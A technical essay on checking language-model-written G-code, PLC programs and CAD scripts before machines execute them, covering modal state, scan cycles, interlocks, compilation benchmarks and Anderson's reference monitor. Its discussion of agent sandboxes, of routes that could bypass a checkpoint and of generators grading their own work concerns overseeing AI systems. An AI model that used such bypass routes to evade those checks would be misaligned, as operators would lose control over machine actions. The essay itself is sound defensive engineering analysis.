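# Checking G-code, PLC programs and CAD scripts written by language models before machines run them

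## How a written request becomes machine motion

Machine tools, 3D printers and factory equipment run on programs. A milling machine cuts a part by following a list of coordinates and speeds, and an industrial computer runs a bottling line by switching its motors and valves. Engineers write these programs by hand or generate them with conventional software. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now also write them from requests in ordinary English.

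A mistake in such a program can break a cutter, wreck a machine or injure someone. But the program exists as text before anything moves, so there is room for a checkpoint, where a tool or a person checks the code and keeps it from running if it fails. How much a checkpoint can catch depends on what the text contains and on what the machine adds to it afterwards. That differs between the two main routes from text to motion. One route makes parts and ends in G-code, the command language of machine tools and 3D printers. The other operates equipment through a program for a programmable logic controller (PLC).

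### From a shape to a cutting path

The first route begins with computer-aided design (CAD). Most designers draw a part on screen, but its geometry can also come from a CAD script, a program that builds the part when it runs. In OpenSCAD, a free scripting system, a plate with a hole is a box minus a cylinder:

```
difference() {
  cube([60, 40, 8]);
  translate([30, 20, -1]) cylinder(h = 10, d = 6);
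}
```

Running the script produces a solid model of a plate 60 by 40 by 8 millimetres with a 6-millimetre hole through the middle. OpenSCAD has no units, but the software downstream usually reads the numbers as millimetres. The script contains no instructions for making the plate.

Computer-aided manufacturing (CAM) software plans cutting paths from the model. HSMWorks' *Fundamentals of CNC Machining* (2016) teaches a workflow in which the programmer first sets a coordinate system and the size of the raw stock, then picks a cutting tool, its speeds and the surfaces to cut, and verifies the resulting path. The plan also depends on the machine's limits. One exercise in the book uses a cutter an eighth of an inch wide with two cutting edges. The recommended cutting speed requires 9,168 revolutions per minute, but the machine reaches only 7,500. The programmer therefore sets 7,500 and uses it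 to calculate the feed rate, the speed at which the tool advances: 7,500 revolutions per minute × 0.003 inches per edge × 2 edges = 45 inches per minute.

A post-processor then translates the plan into G-code for one specific machine, because G-code is a loose standard. *RS274/NGC Interpreter*, a language manual from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that a program written for one machine probably will not run on a machine from another maker.

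3D printing follows a shorter version of this route. He, Nandi and Pai (2025) compare the process to a compiler in *Formalizing Linear Motion G-Code for Invariant Checking and Differential Testing*. The CAD software reduces the model to a mesh of triangles, and a program called a slicer cuts the mesh into horizontal layers and writes the G-code. A part of height *H* printed in layers of height *h* needs *H*/*h* layers, rounded up, so the 8-millimetre plate at 0.2 millimetres per layer needs 40.

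### Five lines of G-code

HSMWorks prints a short program that mills a square outline and drills a hole. Here are five of its early lines, without their line numbers and without a coolant command that sits among them:

```
G54
G0 X-0.025 Y-0.275
G43 Z1. H1
Z0.1
G1 Z-0.1 F18.
```

An earlier line has already selected inches and absolute coordinates.

`G54` selects a work offset. The controller measures positions from the machine's home, a fixed point at the limits of its travel, while the programmer measures from a convenient point on the part, such as a corner of the block. The work offset is the distance between these two points along each axis. An operator clamps the stock in place, finds the corner with a probe or an edge finder, and enters the distances in a table in the controller. In the book's sample table, the `G54` row holds 14.2567 inches for X and 6.6597 for Y. These numbers do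 not appear in the program. The open-source controller LinuxCNC saves its offsets in a file, so values from an earlier job remain after a restart until someone replaces them.

`G0` is a rapid move, made as fast as the machine can go, here to a position given in X and Y. The third line, `G43 Z1. H1`, applies a tool length offset. Tools stick out of the spindle by different amounts, and the controller needs the length of the current one to place its tip correctly. `H1` points to row 1 of a second table that the operator has filled in. The tip then moves to one inch above the part's zero level. According to NIST, the H number should match the slot of the tool in the spindle but does not have to, so a line that points to the wrong tool's length is still legal code. (A line that omits the offset altogether can be worse, as a calculation in the section on cutting paths shows.)

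The fourth line holds only a coordinate. Because `G0` is still in force, the controller makes another rapid move, down to a tenth of an inch above zero. Settings that persist like this make up the program's modal state. In the last line, `G1` replaces `G0`, and the tool feeds in a straight line at 18 inches per minute to cutting depth, a tenth of an inch below zero. If `G1` were deleted, the line would still be valid, but the tool would plunge to the same depth at full rapid speed.

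NIST sorts modal commands into groups, with one member of each group active at a time. One group chooses between inches and millimetres, and another between absolute positions and distances from the current point. `X1.` can therefore mean four different movements, and a checker has to trace every earlier line to tell which one applies. If the program never sets a mode, the controller uses its default or whatever mode was already active. Careful programmers start with a line that sets these modes.

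What a G-code command does also depends on the machine's dialect. In NIST's version of the language, `G0` moves all axes together in a straight line. On the machines that HSMWorks describes, each axis runs at its own top speed until it arrives, so the tool can take a bent path and hit a clamp that the straight path would miss. `G43` without an H number is an error in the NIST language, but LinuxCNC's *Changes from RS274/NGC* says that LinuxCNC then uses the length of the loaded tool. Slicers write long G-code programs with no branches, but LinuxCNC also accepts if-else logic and subroutines.

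In the last step, the controller sends a signal to a servomotor on each axis, the motor turns a screw, and the screw moves the table or the spindle column. A sensor reports the actual position back, and the controller corrects any difference from the commanded one. This feedback makes the machine accurate to within a few ten-thousandths of an inch, but the machine follows a wrong command just as accurately. HSMWorks cautions that rapid moves on some machines exceed 1,000 inches per minute, and that a wrong offset can cause a crash before the operator reaches the emergency stop.

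A G-code program relies on fixtures, raw stock, tools and offset tables that it does not contain, so it is complete only together with this setup.

### The PLC and its scan cycle

G-code runs from its first line to its last and stops, while a PLC program repeats an endless cycle of reading sensors and setting outputs. The outputs drive actuators, which are devices such as motors, valves and grippers that turn a control signal into physical action.

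A PLC runs its program in repeated passes called scan cycles. Rockwell Automation's *Execution Rules* gives the order for one manufacturer's controllers: read the inputs, run the program, handle messages, update the outputs, save the values that must survive a power cut, and wait for the next cycle. The textbook *Programmable Logic Controllers* (2012) explains that the processor copies the inputs into a table at the start of the cycle and sets the outputs at the end. The program therefore misses any sensor pulse that begins and ends between two of these copies. If the program takes longer than its allotted time, Rockwell's controller keeps running and sets an overrun flag, but the application no longer runs in real time.

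The international standard IEC 61131-3 defines the programming languages for PLCs. Its current edition, IEC (2025), specifies Structured Text, which resembles an ordinary programming language; two graphical languages, ladder diagram and function block diagram; and a notation for organising programs into steps. Older sources list five languages because earlier editions also included Instruction List.

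Ladder diagram imitates the relay circuits that PLCs replaced. The example below, which Autonomy Logic's *Worked example* describes as a first-week exercise, starts and stops a motor with two push buttons:

```
|    start            stop          motor  |
|----| |------+-------|/|------------( )---|
|             |                            |
|    motor    |                            |
|----| |------+                            |
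```

The vertical lines stand for the two sides of a power supply. The symbol `| |` is a contact that conducts when its variable is true, `|/|` conducts when its variable is false, and `( )` is the output, which becomes true if there is a conducting path from the left. In Structured Text the same function takes one line:

```
motor := (start OR motor) AND NOT stop;
```

The variable `motor` appears on both sides of the assignment, so each scan uses its value from the previous scan. This keeps the motor running after the operator lets go of the start button.

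| Scan | Start button | Stop button | Motor before | Motor after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | released | released | off | off |
| 2 | pressed | released | off | on |
| 3 | released | released | on | on |
| 4 | released | pressed | on | off |

Scans 1 and 3 have identical inputs but opposite results, so a checker needs the history of earlier scans as well as the current inputs to predict what a PLC program will do.

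Some PLC memory also survives a power cut. According to AutomationDirect's *plc scan fundamentals*, the PLC restores retained values before it first reads its inputs. If the programmer has declared `motor` as retained, the line above switches the motor back on when power returns, without anyone pressing a button. The declaration may be far from that line.

With a timer, a PLC program's output can depend on inputs from many earlier scans. A standard on-delay timer switches its output on only after its input has stayed true for a set time, and resets if the input becomes false. With a scan every 10 milliseconds, a five-second delay spans 500 scans. Timers are one kind of function block, a piece of program that preserves some of its variables between calls (Darvas, Majzik and Blanco Viñuela, 2017, *PLC Program Translation for Verification Purposes*).

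Whether a PLC program is correct also depends on how the machine is wired. The example assumes that pressing the stop button makes `stop` true. Engineers usually wire stop buttons so that a press makes `stop` false, because a broken wire then has the same effect as a press. With that wiring, the line needs `AND stop` instead of `AND NOT stop`, and a reviewer can't tell which version is right from the program alone.

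### Where the two routes meet

A computer-controlled machine tool normally contains both kinds of controller, often in one cabinet. The motion controller interprets the G-code and drives the axes, while a PLC controls the doors, tool changer, clamps and coolant. G-code operates these through M commands, such as `M6` to change the tool, `M8` to turn coolant on and `M9` to turn it off. In a typical tool change, the motion controller reads `M6` and passes the request to the PLC. The PLC program confirms that the spindle has stopped, releases the old tool, loads the new one, checks the clamp sensor and signals completion. The next line of G-code runs only after that signal. The machine builder usually writes this PLC program once, and thousands of G-code programs then depend on it.

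### Safety interlocks

A safety interlock blocks or stops hazardous motion. On a milling machine, a switch on the guard door cuts power to the drives when the door opens, or a lock keeps the door shut until the spindle stops. The ordinary PLC program often also checks the door before starting a cycle, but engineers do not rely on that check to protect people.

An ordinary PLC can fail with an output stuck on, and a stop function inside it would fail too. Production staff also edit its program often to adjust timings and add products, and any edit could disable a protective function in the same code. Designers therefore build interlocks from dedicated relays or put them in a safety controller. This is a PLC that typically processes everything twice, compares the results, tests its own circuits, and switches its outputs off when it finds a discrepancy. Engineers validate its program separately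 and restrict who can change it. Some products run the safety program and the ordinary one in the same housing and keep them separate in software. Safety systems may also allow fewer programming languages. Darvas and colleagues report that restrictions at the physics laboratory CERN rule out Structured Text in some of them.

This separation limits how badly a faulty ordinary program written by a language model can hurt people, provided the model cannot alter the safety program. It protects the equipment much less, because a tool can still drive into a vise when the door is closed and every interlock is satisfied.

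### Where a language model can enter

A language model can enter either route at several points. The later it enters the first route, the more of the machine's behaviour its output determines, and the less conventional software there is between that output and the motors.

| What the model produces | What it decides | What others still supply |
|---|---|---|
| CAD script | Shape and dimensions | CAM plan, post-processor, setup |
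| CAM plan | Tools, order of cuts, speeds, depths | Path calculation, post-processor, setup |
| G-code | Every move and every mode | Setup |
| PLC program | How outputs follow from inputs and memory | Wiring, equipment, safety controller |
| Direct function calls | The next action | Limits inside the functions, setup, safety controller |

A model that writes a CAD script leaves the choice of cutter and path to CAM software, which has the machine's data. A model that writes G-code directly has to do the work of both the CAM software and the post-processor, including using the machine's dialect of G-code. For PLC programs, *LLM4PLC* (Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues, 2024) used a model first to draft a design from an engineer's description of the plant, then to write the Structured Text. Automation vendors now sell agents for similar work.

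A language model can also control a machine by calling functions directly, without writing a program. Software inside a machine controller already breaks G-code down into elementary functions. NIST's interpreter, for instance, turns one deep-drilling command into a long series of straight feeds and rapid moves. If an engineer gives a language model access to functions like these, the model can call one and use the result to choose the next. A checker can still examine each call before it runs, but nobody can simulate the whole job before the first movement because the later calls do not exist yet.

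## What code must satisfy to serve as a checkpoint

A checkpoint must test code before the code can move a machine, and it must block code that fails. A simulator that predicts a collision is not a checkpoint if the operator can still run the program.

Other safeguards act later than a checkpoint. Suppose a G-code file drives the cutter into the vise. A runtime monitor, which watches the machine as it works, may detect the rising spindle load and stop the axes, but only after the cutter has hit the vise. The door interlock does not react because the door is closed, and a log records the crash for later investigation. A checkpoint with an accurate model of the vise could have rejected the file before anyone loaded it. Monitors and interlocks are still needed because no file shows that a cutter is worn or that someone has opened the guard.

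### Five premises

Call the language model that writes the code the generator, and the tool or person that judges it the checker. The argument that intermediate code gives a real checkpoint then needs five premises:

1. Every command that causes motion passes through the code.
2. The code plus a stated setup fixes the motion closely enough.
3. The standard of correctness does not come from the generator.
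4. The checker reaches a verdict in time, and a failure blocks release.
5. The code that runs is the code that the checker judged.

If all five premises are true and the checker makes no mistakes, the machine makes only movements that meet an outside standard. Each premise is open to a serious objection.

Few machines take all their motion commands from one program. A machinist can move the axes by hand from the control panel. `M6` in a G-code file starts a tool change, but the movements are in the PLC program, so a checker that reads only the G-code misses them. *PLCBench* (2026), a benchmark of what AI agents can do with access to a PLC, notes that network clients reach the PLC's variables at run time through the vendor's own interface. A client with write permission could switch on a pump without changing the program. Code can therefore serve as a checkpoint only if it carries every command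 for the job in question, and someone has listed the other routes to the actuators and either closed each one or put a check on it.

Much of what determines the motion is also missing from the code. *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* (2026) points out that a logically sound toolpath can still end in a collision after someone changes a fixture or the size of the stock. PLC programs also depend on their surroundings. In *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, Kersting and Benndorf (2026) connected a language model to a small plant that sorts metal discs by colour. Besides giving it the list of inputs and outputs, the signal names and existing programs, they had to explain where the disc magazines stood, what a sensor reads when a magazine is loaded, and in what order the actuators came along the belt. A checker needs the same facts to judge what the discs will do.

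How precisely the code must determine the tool's motion depends on the margin for error. Suppose a simulation finds that the tool clears every clamp by at least *d*, and that errors in the setup and the machine can shift the tool by at most *e*. The real tool will also clear the clamps if *d* is greater than *e*. With a clearance of 0.1 inches, positioning errors of a few ten-thousandths of an inch won't cause a collision. But an operator who enters the sample work offset of 14.2567 inches as 14.5267 shifts every cut by 0.27 inches, and the tool may hit a clamp even though the program passed the simulation. So whoever runs the simulation has to record the setup it assumes, and someone has to confirm that setup at the machine.

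The standard that code is checked against often starts as the same English request that the generator read. Someone has to turn that request into a property, a precise statement that the program must satisfy. If the generator does this too, the code and the property can contain the same mistake, and the check will pass. Siemens advertises that its Eigen Engineering Agent, which automates PLC engineering, evaluates its own performance against the project's requirements and repeats the work until it is ready for review. Those requirements come from outside the generator, but the generator still interprets them when it evaluates itself.

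Some standards avoid the problem because they do not depend on the request. For example, the tool must never enter the vise, and a motor's forward and reverse outputs must never be on together. A machine builder can write such rules once and apply them to every program. They protect the equipment well, but they don't show whether a hole is in the right place.

When the code is a file, it can wait overnight for a slow check, so getting a verdict in time is easy. Keeping rejected programs from running is harder, because a rejection can hold up production, and staff under pressure will look for a way to run the program anyway. A checker may also time out without a verdict, and the code serves as a checkpoint only if the plant treats a timeout as a failure.

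Current engineering tools mostly rely on a person to block code. Kersting and Benndorf built a ladder of four levels: the model gives advice, writes code on request, has it compiled when the engineer triggers this, and deploys it to the PLC only after the engineer explicitly confirms. Siemens keeps its Eigen agent for process plants separate from the running plant, and engineers use established testing and approval procedures to decide what moves to production. A person who can refuse does provide a real block, but the Kersting and Benndorf ladder has no level for testing how the code behaves, so the engineer who confirms deployment may have little more to go on than a successful compilation and a reading of the code.

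Finally, the code that runs is rarely the exact text that the checker read. Engineers usually compile PLC programs into another form before the controller runs them, and a G-code controller applies its own dialect. Operators also edit programs at the machine. To guard against edits, a plant can store a fingerprint of the approved file, a short number computed from its contents, and refuse any file with a different one. SemaPLC, a system for generating and testing PLC programs, similarly cancels earlier verdicts when a program is edited. Even identical code can act differently if the PLC's memory differs. In Kersting and Benndorf's example, the engineer deploying a new program chooses to delete the retained values and variable states. If those had stayed, the program would have started from another state, possibly one that nobody had considered.

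### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) dealt with a related problem in computer security. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and the main danger was a legitimate user who wrote a program to get at other people's secrets. Anderson's panel recommended a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do.

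Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough to analyze and test completely. The study applies these requirements to a commercial computer of the time, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs needed the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran without that confinement, so the system did not always invoke the check. The operating system could not serve as the mechanism either, because it was far too large, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, and testers had already broken into it several times.

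Two of Anderson's requirements largely overlap with the five premises. One is that the system always invokes the checking mechanism, so no command can avoid it and its refusals take effect. The other is that the mechanism is tamper-proof, so the generator cannot alter the checker or its rules. Anderson extended this concern to the tools that build the software, for which someone must either certify that a compiler contains no hidden trapdoors or check its output independently. This is good advice for compiled PLC code too.

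The requirement that the checker be small has no counterpart among the five premises, but it supports their assumption that the checker makes no mistakes. A short script that compares every coordinate with the machine's travel limits could meet it. A full machining simulator probably could not, and a second language model used as a reviewer certainly could not. Anderson was also sceptical of testing by attack. He argued that if a team of testers fails to break into a system, its security remains unknown. A simulation that finds no fault is a little more informative, but it still doesn't show whether the runs it didn't try contain faults.

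The comparison is limited because a reference monitor decides whether a user may take an action, while a checkpoint has to decide whether the action is right. Anderson could also assume that the hardware worked properly, so permission to read a file determined what would happen next. When a machine lowers a cutter by a tenth of an inch, the result also depends on what is in the cutter's path, so a checkpoint for machines needs a premise about the setup that a reference monitor does not.

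### Rockwell's agent runtime

Recent software from Rockwell Automation illustrates the difference between permission and correctness. *Rockwell launches AI orchestration platform for factories* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports the October launch of FactoryTalk Conductor, which lets engineers start a task with a plain-language prompt and connects AI agents to the tools the task needs. These tools include Studio 5000 Logix Designer, for writing PLC programs, and Logix Echo and Emulate3D, which emulate controllers and simulate equipment.

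On 3 December, Rockwell Automation (2026) announced a demonstration in which a Conductor agent writes PLC code offline on a computer at the plant. The agent works inside OpenShell, an open runtime in NVIDIA's toolkit for AI agents. OpenShell isolates the agent and controls which files, networks, credentials and systems it can reach. It enforces these limits from outside the agent, denies access by default, and can block and record attempts to exceed them.

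This is close to what Anderson had in mind. NVIDIA says its OpenShell runtime verifies permissions before any action executes and that the model's output cannot influence enforcement. According to NVIDIA's documentation, OpenShell locks the rules for files and processes when it creates an agent's isolated environment, but the network rules can change while the agent runs. Anyone who can change the network rules therefore has to count as part of the protection.

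OpenShell could help a checkpoint by blocking ways to bypass it. If the network rules leave out the PLC's address, the agent cannot write to the PLC directly and has to hand over a file, which a checker can then judge. That check is still needed because an agent that respects every limit can write a program that starts the wrong motor. Rockwell's announcement covers access and doesn't mention testing the generated code. Such a test could naturally run in the emulation and simulation tools that Conductor links to, although neither Rockwell nor Lagonsin describes a rule that blocks deployment after a failed simulation.

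### Five cases

The premises do not hold equally well for everything a language model might produce. The table gives the result for five cases.

| Case | All motion passes through it | It fixes the motion | Outside standard | Verdict in time | Same code runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-code without branches | Yes, apart from manual moves and PLC functions | Yes, given the setup | Collision rules, part model | Yes | If nobody edits it |
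| PLC program | Mostly | Only the response to each history of inputs | Properties for that plant | Yes, before deployment | After compilation, if nobody edits it |
| CAD script | No | No, only the shape | Drawing or specification | Yes | Other software writes the machine code |
| Calls to machine functions | If no other route exists | One call at a time | Rules for valid calls | Only if the check is fast | If the machine's state has not changed |
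| Learned robot policy | No readable code | No | Test tasks, motion limits | Before deployment, for the tests tried | Yes, if the weights stay fixed |

G-code without branches is the best case. Its commanded path doesn't depend on anything that happens during the cut, so a checker that has the offsets, the dialect and the starting modes can work out every commanded position in advance. The operator can still slow the feed with a dial, which changes the timing and perhaps the finish, but the tool follows the same path.

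A PLC program sets a rule for responding to inputs that arrive later, so it has no such path. In the motor example, the start and stop buttons allow four combinations per scan, which makes 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible input histories over ten scans. Over the 500 scans of a five-second delay, the number of histories has 302 digits, too many for any checker to go through one at a time.

A checker may not need to try every sequence of inputs to a PLC program, because the program stores so little from one scan to the next. The line `motor := (start OR motor) AND NOT stop` depends on three true-or-false values, the two buttons and the motor's previous state, so eight cases cover every possible history. In the four cases where `stop` is true, `motor` becomes false. This proves that the program switches the motor output off in any scan where it reads `stop` as true, whatever happened before. Timers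 and counters multiply the cases, and a claim about the plant (the equipment and material under control) also needs a model of how the plant reacts. A check can still support a strong verdict, but the verdict has to cover all permitted inputs or be labelled as covering only a sample.

A CAD script defines a shape, so checking it can catch a wrong dimension before anyone plans a cut. The G-code needs a separate checkpoint because it controls how the machine moves.

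### Calls through a tool interface

When an agent calls functions one after another, the effect on the checkpoint depends on whether the functions belong to engineering software or to a machine.

Siemens has so far shown the engineering side, with a workflow presented in November 2026 and developed with the company AGIBOT that designs 3D-printed grippers for a humanoid robot. The user describes an object and a task. An agent selects a type of gripper, adapts its geometry, simulates it, validates the robot interface and handling, and prepares the data for printing. The agent uses the engineering software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to external tools. The workflow produces the print data before the printer moves, so the data can still be checked.

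Siemens is extending the approach to a production cell at its electronics factory in Erlangen, with EOS and AM Solutions. The cell will combine additive manufacturing, automation and software in one process chain and adapt to different components. Siemens says the cell is still being created and does not state that an agent will call the machines' functions directly.

*LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026) tests direct calls in a simulation of a small factory, where six modules around a hexagonal conveyor place wooden blocks on plates. Each module offers a few functions, such as `LoadUnload`, `Insert` and `Inspect`. An MCP server passes each of the agent's calls to the module over OPC UA, an industrial communication standard.

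Before each turn of the model, a separate program checks the factory's state and removes the functions that are physically impossible at that moment. For instance, the model cannot request an inspection until the module has loaded a plate. This filter has merits as a checkpoint because its rules do not come from the model, it runs before the call, and the model cannot choose a function that the filter has removed.

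The filter cannot check whether a call is right for the job. If a plate is in the assembly module, `Insert` is a valid function even if the agent names the wrong magazine and puts the wrong block on the plate. In this factory, the inspection module can find the mistake afterwards and the recycling module can remove the block, but a wrong cut by a milling machine cannot be undone. The filter also runs before the model starts reasoning. Where several agents share a conveyor, the state could change before the chosen call arrives, so the controller has to check again.

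A call may also report success and do nothing. Köhle and colleagues included such silent faults in their nine production challenges and ran each challenge ten times with each arrangement of agents. A single agent with all the functions and a group of agents that messaged each other both solved 93 percent on average. Only a third arrangement, with one coordinating agent, solved a silent conveyor fault in all ten runs. It sent the plates around the blocked segment, although nobody had programmed it to handle failures.

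That result is the best argument for live calls, but nobody could have approved the detour in advance. If the same kind of agent instead writes a fixed production sequence offline, a checker can examine the whole sequence before it runs, but the sequence will handle only the faults its author anticipated. A factory could use a checked sequence for normal work and allow live calls only for recovery, within a narrow set of functions whose worst outcome is acceptable.

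### Robots without readable code

A learned robot policy is a neural network that turns camera images and joint positions into motor commands, often many times a second. Engineers train it on examples or by trial and error, and nobody writes down its rules.

The network's numerical weights are still stored in a file, and a factory can confirm that it is running the weights somebody tested. Like a PLC program, a policy is a fixed set of rules for responding to inputs, but it is much harder to check. A checker can go through all eight cases in the motor example. One colour image of 640 by 480 pixels contains 921,600 values, and nobody can read from the weights what the robot will do with a given image. Tests in simulation or behind a fence can sample the robot's behaviour, but they cannot cover all of it.

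Some robot policies output a short sequence of upcoming positions at once. A fast checker can compare these with speed limits and forbidden zones before the robot moves, which provides a limited checkpoint against collisions with objects in known positions. The checker cannot determine from the sequence whether the robot is reaching for the right part.

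## What it shows when generated PLC code compiles

A PLC can run a Structured Text program only after a compiler has translated it for the controller, so the compiler is usually the first check. It checks the program against the language definition in seconds, and code that fails cannot run. But compiling shows only that the program is well formed.

According to *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), compilation checks syntax, types, symbols, interfaces and whether new code fits the project around it (the integrated build). The result also depends on the vendor's dialect, because PLC makers have each modified the standard language.

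| Requirement | Code that breaks it |
|---|---|
| Syntax | `IF start THEN motor := TRUE;` with no `END_IF` |
| Types | `motor := 'on';` where `motor` is a true-or-false variable |
| Declared symbols | `moter := TRUE;` where only `motor` exists |
| Interfaces | A call that gives a timer an input it does not have |
| Vendor dialect | `END_IF` with no semicolon after it, in Siemens's dialect |

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2024) note in *A Multi-Agent Framework for Extensible Structured Text Generation in PLCs* that CODESYS, a widely used PLC programming platform, accepts the last example. A claim that code compiles should therefore name the compiler.

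Language models make all these kinds of mistakes. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026), Chen, Hu and colleagues sorted 146 compilation failures from five models by the first error message. Malformed statements and declarations accounted for 78, while wrong types, malformed expressions and invalid variable references accounted for 21 each.

A program can avoid every one of these errors and still do the wrong thing. Tu and colleagues give the example of an output that a program declares but never sets. If that output opens a valve, the program compiles and the valve stays shut. Chen and colleagues found a less obvious case when GPT-4o wrote a shift register, a row of bits that each move one place along at every step. Its assignments ran in this order:

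```
Q0 := D0;
Q1 := Q0;
Q2 := Q1;
Q3 := Q2;
```

The PLC executes the lines from top to bottom, so `Q0` already holds the new value by the second line, and the remaining lines copy it to the other three bits. Starting from 1111 with a new input of 0, the program produces 0000 instead of 0111. The same four lines in reverse order are correct, and both versions compile.

### The repair loop in LLM4PLC

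A compiler can also help a model correct its code. Fakih and colleagues, at the University of California, Irvine and Siemens, built LLM4PLC around such a correction loop, and later PLC generators use similar ones.

Before writing Structured Text, the model plans the program as a state machine. The plan lists the states, each covering one operation, and the conditions for moving between them. In the plan for a small automated warehouse, the state machine leaves its first state when someone presses the red button and the arm is not already holding a component.

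MATIEC, an open-source compiler, checks the code that the language model writes from this plan. If it reports errors, the pipeline passes one of them to the language model, asks for a correction and compiles again. A single missing semicolon can trigger several error messages, so one correction may clear them all. Code that compiles goes on to nuXmv, a model checker, which searches a model of the program's possible states for violations of stated properties. The language model also translates the plant's requirements into nuXmv's input language, with a similar repair loop. An engineer can intervene during this process.

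Fakih and colleagues print excerpts of the warehouse program before and after both checks:

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| `componentHomeSlot: TUPLE OF (INT, INT);` | `componentHomeSlot: ARRAY[1..2] OF INT;` |
| `IF xPos < 1950 THEN` | `IF xPos < 1900 THEN` |
| `IF "RED BTN" THEN` | `IF "RED BTN" AND NOT componentInHand THEN` |

Compiler feedback could have prompted only the first change, because Structured Text has no tuple type and the other two lines are well formed in both versions. The third change restores a condition from the plan. Without it, pressing the button could start a new cycle while the arm still held a component.

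### What the 72 percent counts

The paper's abstract says that LLM4PLC raised the "generation success rate" from 47 to 72 percent. This is a compilation rate. The test used 40 files from OSCAT, a public library of PLC functions, with one attempt at each. With the best configuration, 29 files (72.5 percent) compiled. That configuration used Code Llama 34B, an openly available model that the team had trained further on 596 other OSCAT files, with a sample program in the prompt and MATIEC's error messages as feedback.

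MATIEC's error messages brought the largest gain, which is unsurprising because MATIEC also graded the results. The team had also excluded from the tests any library file that MATIEC could not compile. A program that switched every output off and ignored its inputs would have counted as a success if it compiled. Fakih and colleagues do not report how many of the 40 programs passed nuXmv's verification of their behaviour.

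The abstract's other headline figure, a rise in expert-rated quality from 2.25 to 7.75 out of 10, is for a different model, GPT-4. Experts rated how accurately each program performed its intended function, but they judged this by reading the code, without knowing which model had written it. Code Llama 34B rose from 2.25 to 6.5 on the same question.

The team also deployed one formally verified program on hardware. LLM4PLC generated the code from a plain-language description of the warehouse module in a Fischertechnik miniature factory. Team members took 12 hours on average to write such a program by hand. The pipeline took six minutes, after 32 hours of preparing the fine-tuned model. The run shows that the whole chain can work, but one module is too small a sample to show how often it does.

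### Compiling in the vendors' own tools

MATIEC is unreliable for checking code in vendor dialects. Yang and colleagues found that it sometimes rejected correct code, which leads a model to try to fix faults that do not exist. The later version of their system took error messages directly from CODESYS and from Siemens's engineering software, TIA Portal (Yang, Wu and colleagues, *AutoPLC*, 2025).

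AutoPLC first plans the program, then retrieves similar solved tasks and the vendor functions that the plan may need. Retrieval matters because vendors' dialects can require different data types and instructions for the same task. A queue that accepts any data type can use pointers on a Beckhoff controller, while the Siemens version relies on a proprietary data type and a special copying instruction. After writing the code, the model has up to three rounds to repair it. It corrects declarations first, because one faulty declaration can cause an error at every later use of that variable.

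The team tested AutoPLC on 914 tasks, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the underlying model. The table compares AutoPLC's compilation rates with those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone.

| Tasks | Compiler | Model alone | AutoPLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 718 from OSCAT | CODESYS | 57.7% | 92.9% |
| 151 from a Siemens function library | TIA Portal | 15.2% | 92.7% |
| 45 from a Siemens competition | TIA Portal | 26.7% | 91.1% |

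The model alone did much worse in Siemens's dialect, and AutoPLC nearly closed the gap, which saves engineers much tedious correction. To check whether the compiled programs worked, Yang and colleagues ran test suites on 71 tasks for which both AutoPLC and MapCoder, a general-purpose coding system, had produced code that compiled. AutoPLC passed every test on 35 tasks and MapCoder on 34. AutoPLC had compiled far more of the OSCAT tasks than MapCoder, which compiled only 57 percent, but when both programs compiled, AutoPLC's were barely more likely to pass every test.

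Chen and colleagues compared generated programs with hidden reference programs, scan by scan, on 301 tasks. Across eight models and four methods, including adapted versions of LLM4PLC and AutoPLC, 84 percent of attempts compiled and 72 percent matched the reference. About one in seven compiled programs was therefore wrong, compared with half in the AutoPLC test. Longer programs were wrong more often. When models wrote code directly for tasks whose reference exceeded 80 lines, 73 percent of attempts compiled but only 49 percent behaved correctly, so a third of the compiled programs failed. Because this share varies so much, no fixed correction can convert a compilation rate into a rate of correct programs.

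### Charts and ladder diagrams

Most of this work uses Structured Text, although a 2016 market report put ladder diagram at more than 80 percent of PLC programming worldwide. Zhang and de Sousa (2024), in *Exploring LLM Support for Generating IEC 61131-3 Graphic Language Programs*, asked GPT-4 to draw ladder diagrams out of text characters. None of the diagrams was correct, even for the start-stop motor from the first section. Zhang and de Sousa suspect that the model loses track of the spaces that keep the parts of a diagram aligned.

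That was an early-2024 model, and engineering software does not store ladder diagrams as drawings anyway. According to *ESBMC-GraphPLC* (2026), most tools export XML files in which every contact and coil has a number and lists the numbers of the elements that feed it. A generator has to keep these references consistent. A reference to a nonexistent number should fail on import, but a reference to the wrong existing element can produce a valid diagram of a different circuit. Function block diagrams have the same difficulty, and *Generation of PLC Code using Large Language Models* (2026) found them more error-prone than Structured Text for this reason. That study also reports import, compilation and functional success separately, which makes its results easier to interpret than a single success rate.

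Sequential function charts, the standard's notation for organising programs into steps, are easier to generate. In *LLM4SFC*, Glick, Tchuiev and colleagues (2025) had models write a compact text version of each chart, which ordinary software then converted to XML. As the model wrote, a parser blocked any word or symbol that would break the format. With openly available models, this raised the share of valid charts from about 15 to about 70 percent.

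If the parser enforces the format, a correctly formatted chart is no evidence that the model understood the request. Glick and colleagues therefore also tested whether each chart's steps could run in a sensible order. A chart fails, for example, if it jumps out of one of two parallel branches without synchronising with the other. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, 95 percent of charts were valid and 86 percent passed this test. They call the second figure a safety rate, but it covers only the chart's structure, so a chart that opens the wrong valve at the right step would pass.

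Zhang and de Sousa (2025), in *Converting IEC 61131-3 LD into SFC Using Large Language Model*, fine-tuned GPT-4o mini to convert ladder programs into sequential function charts. The model succeeded on 79 to 91 percent of synthetic examples. It got the structure wrong more often on larger programs, but the share of its output that passed MATIEC's syntax check did not consistently decline as programs grew.

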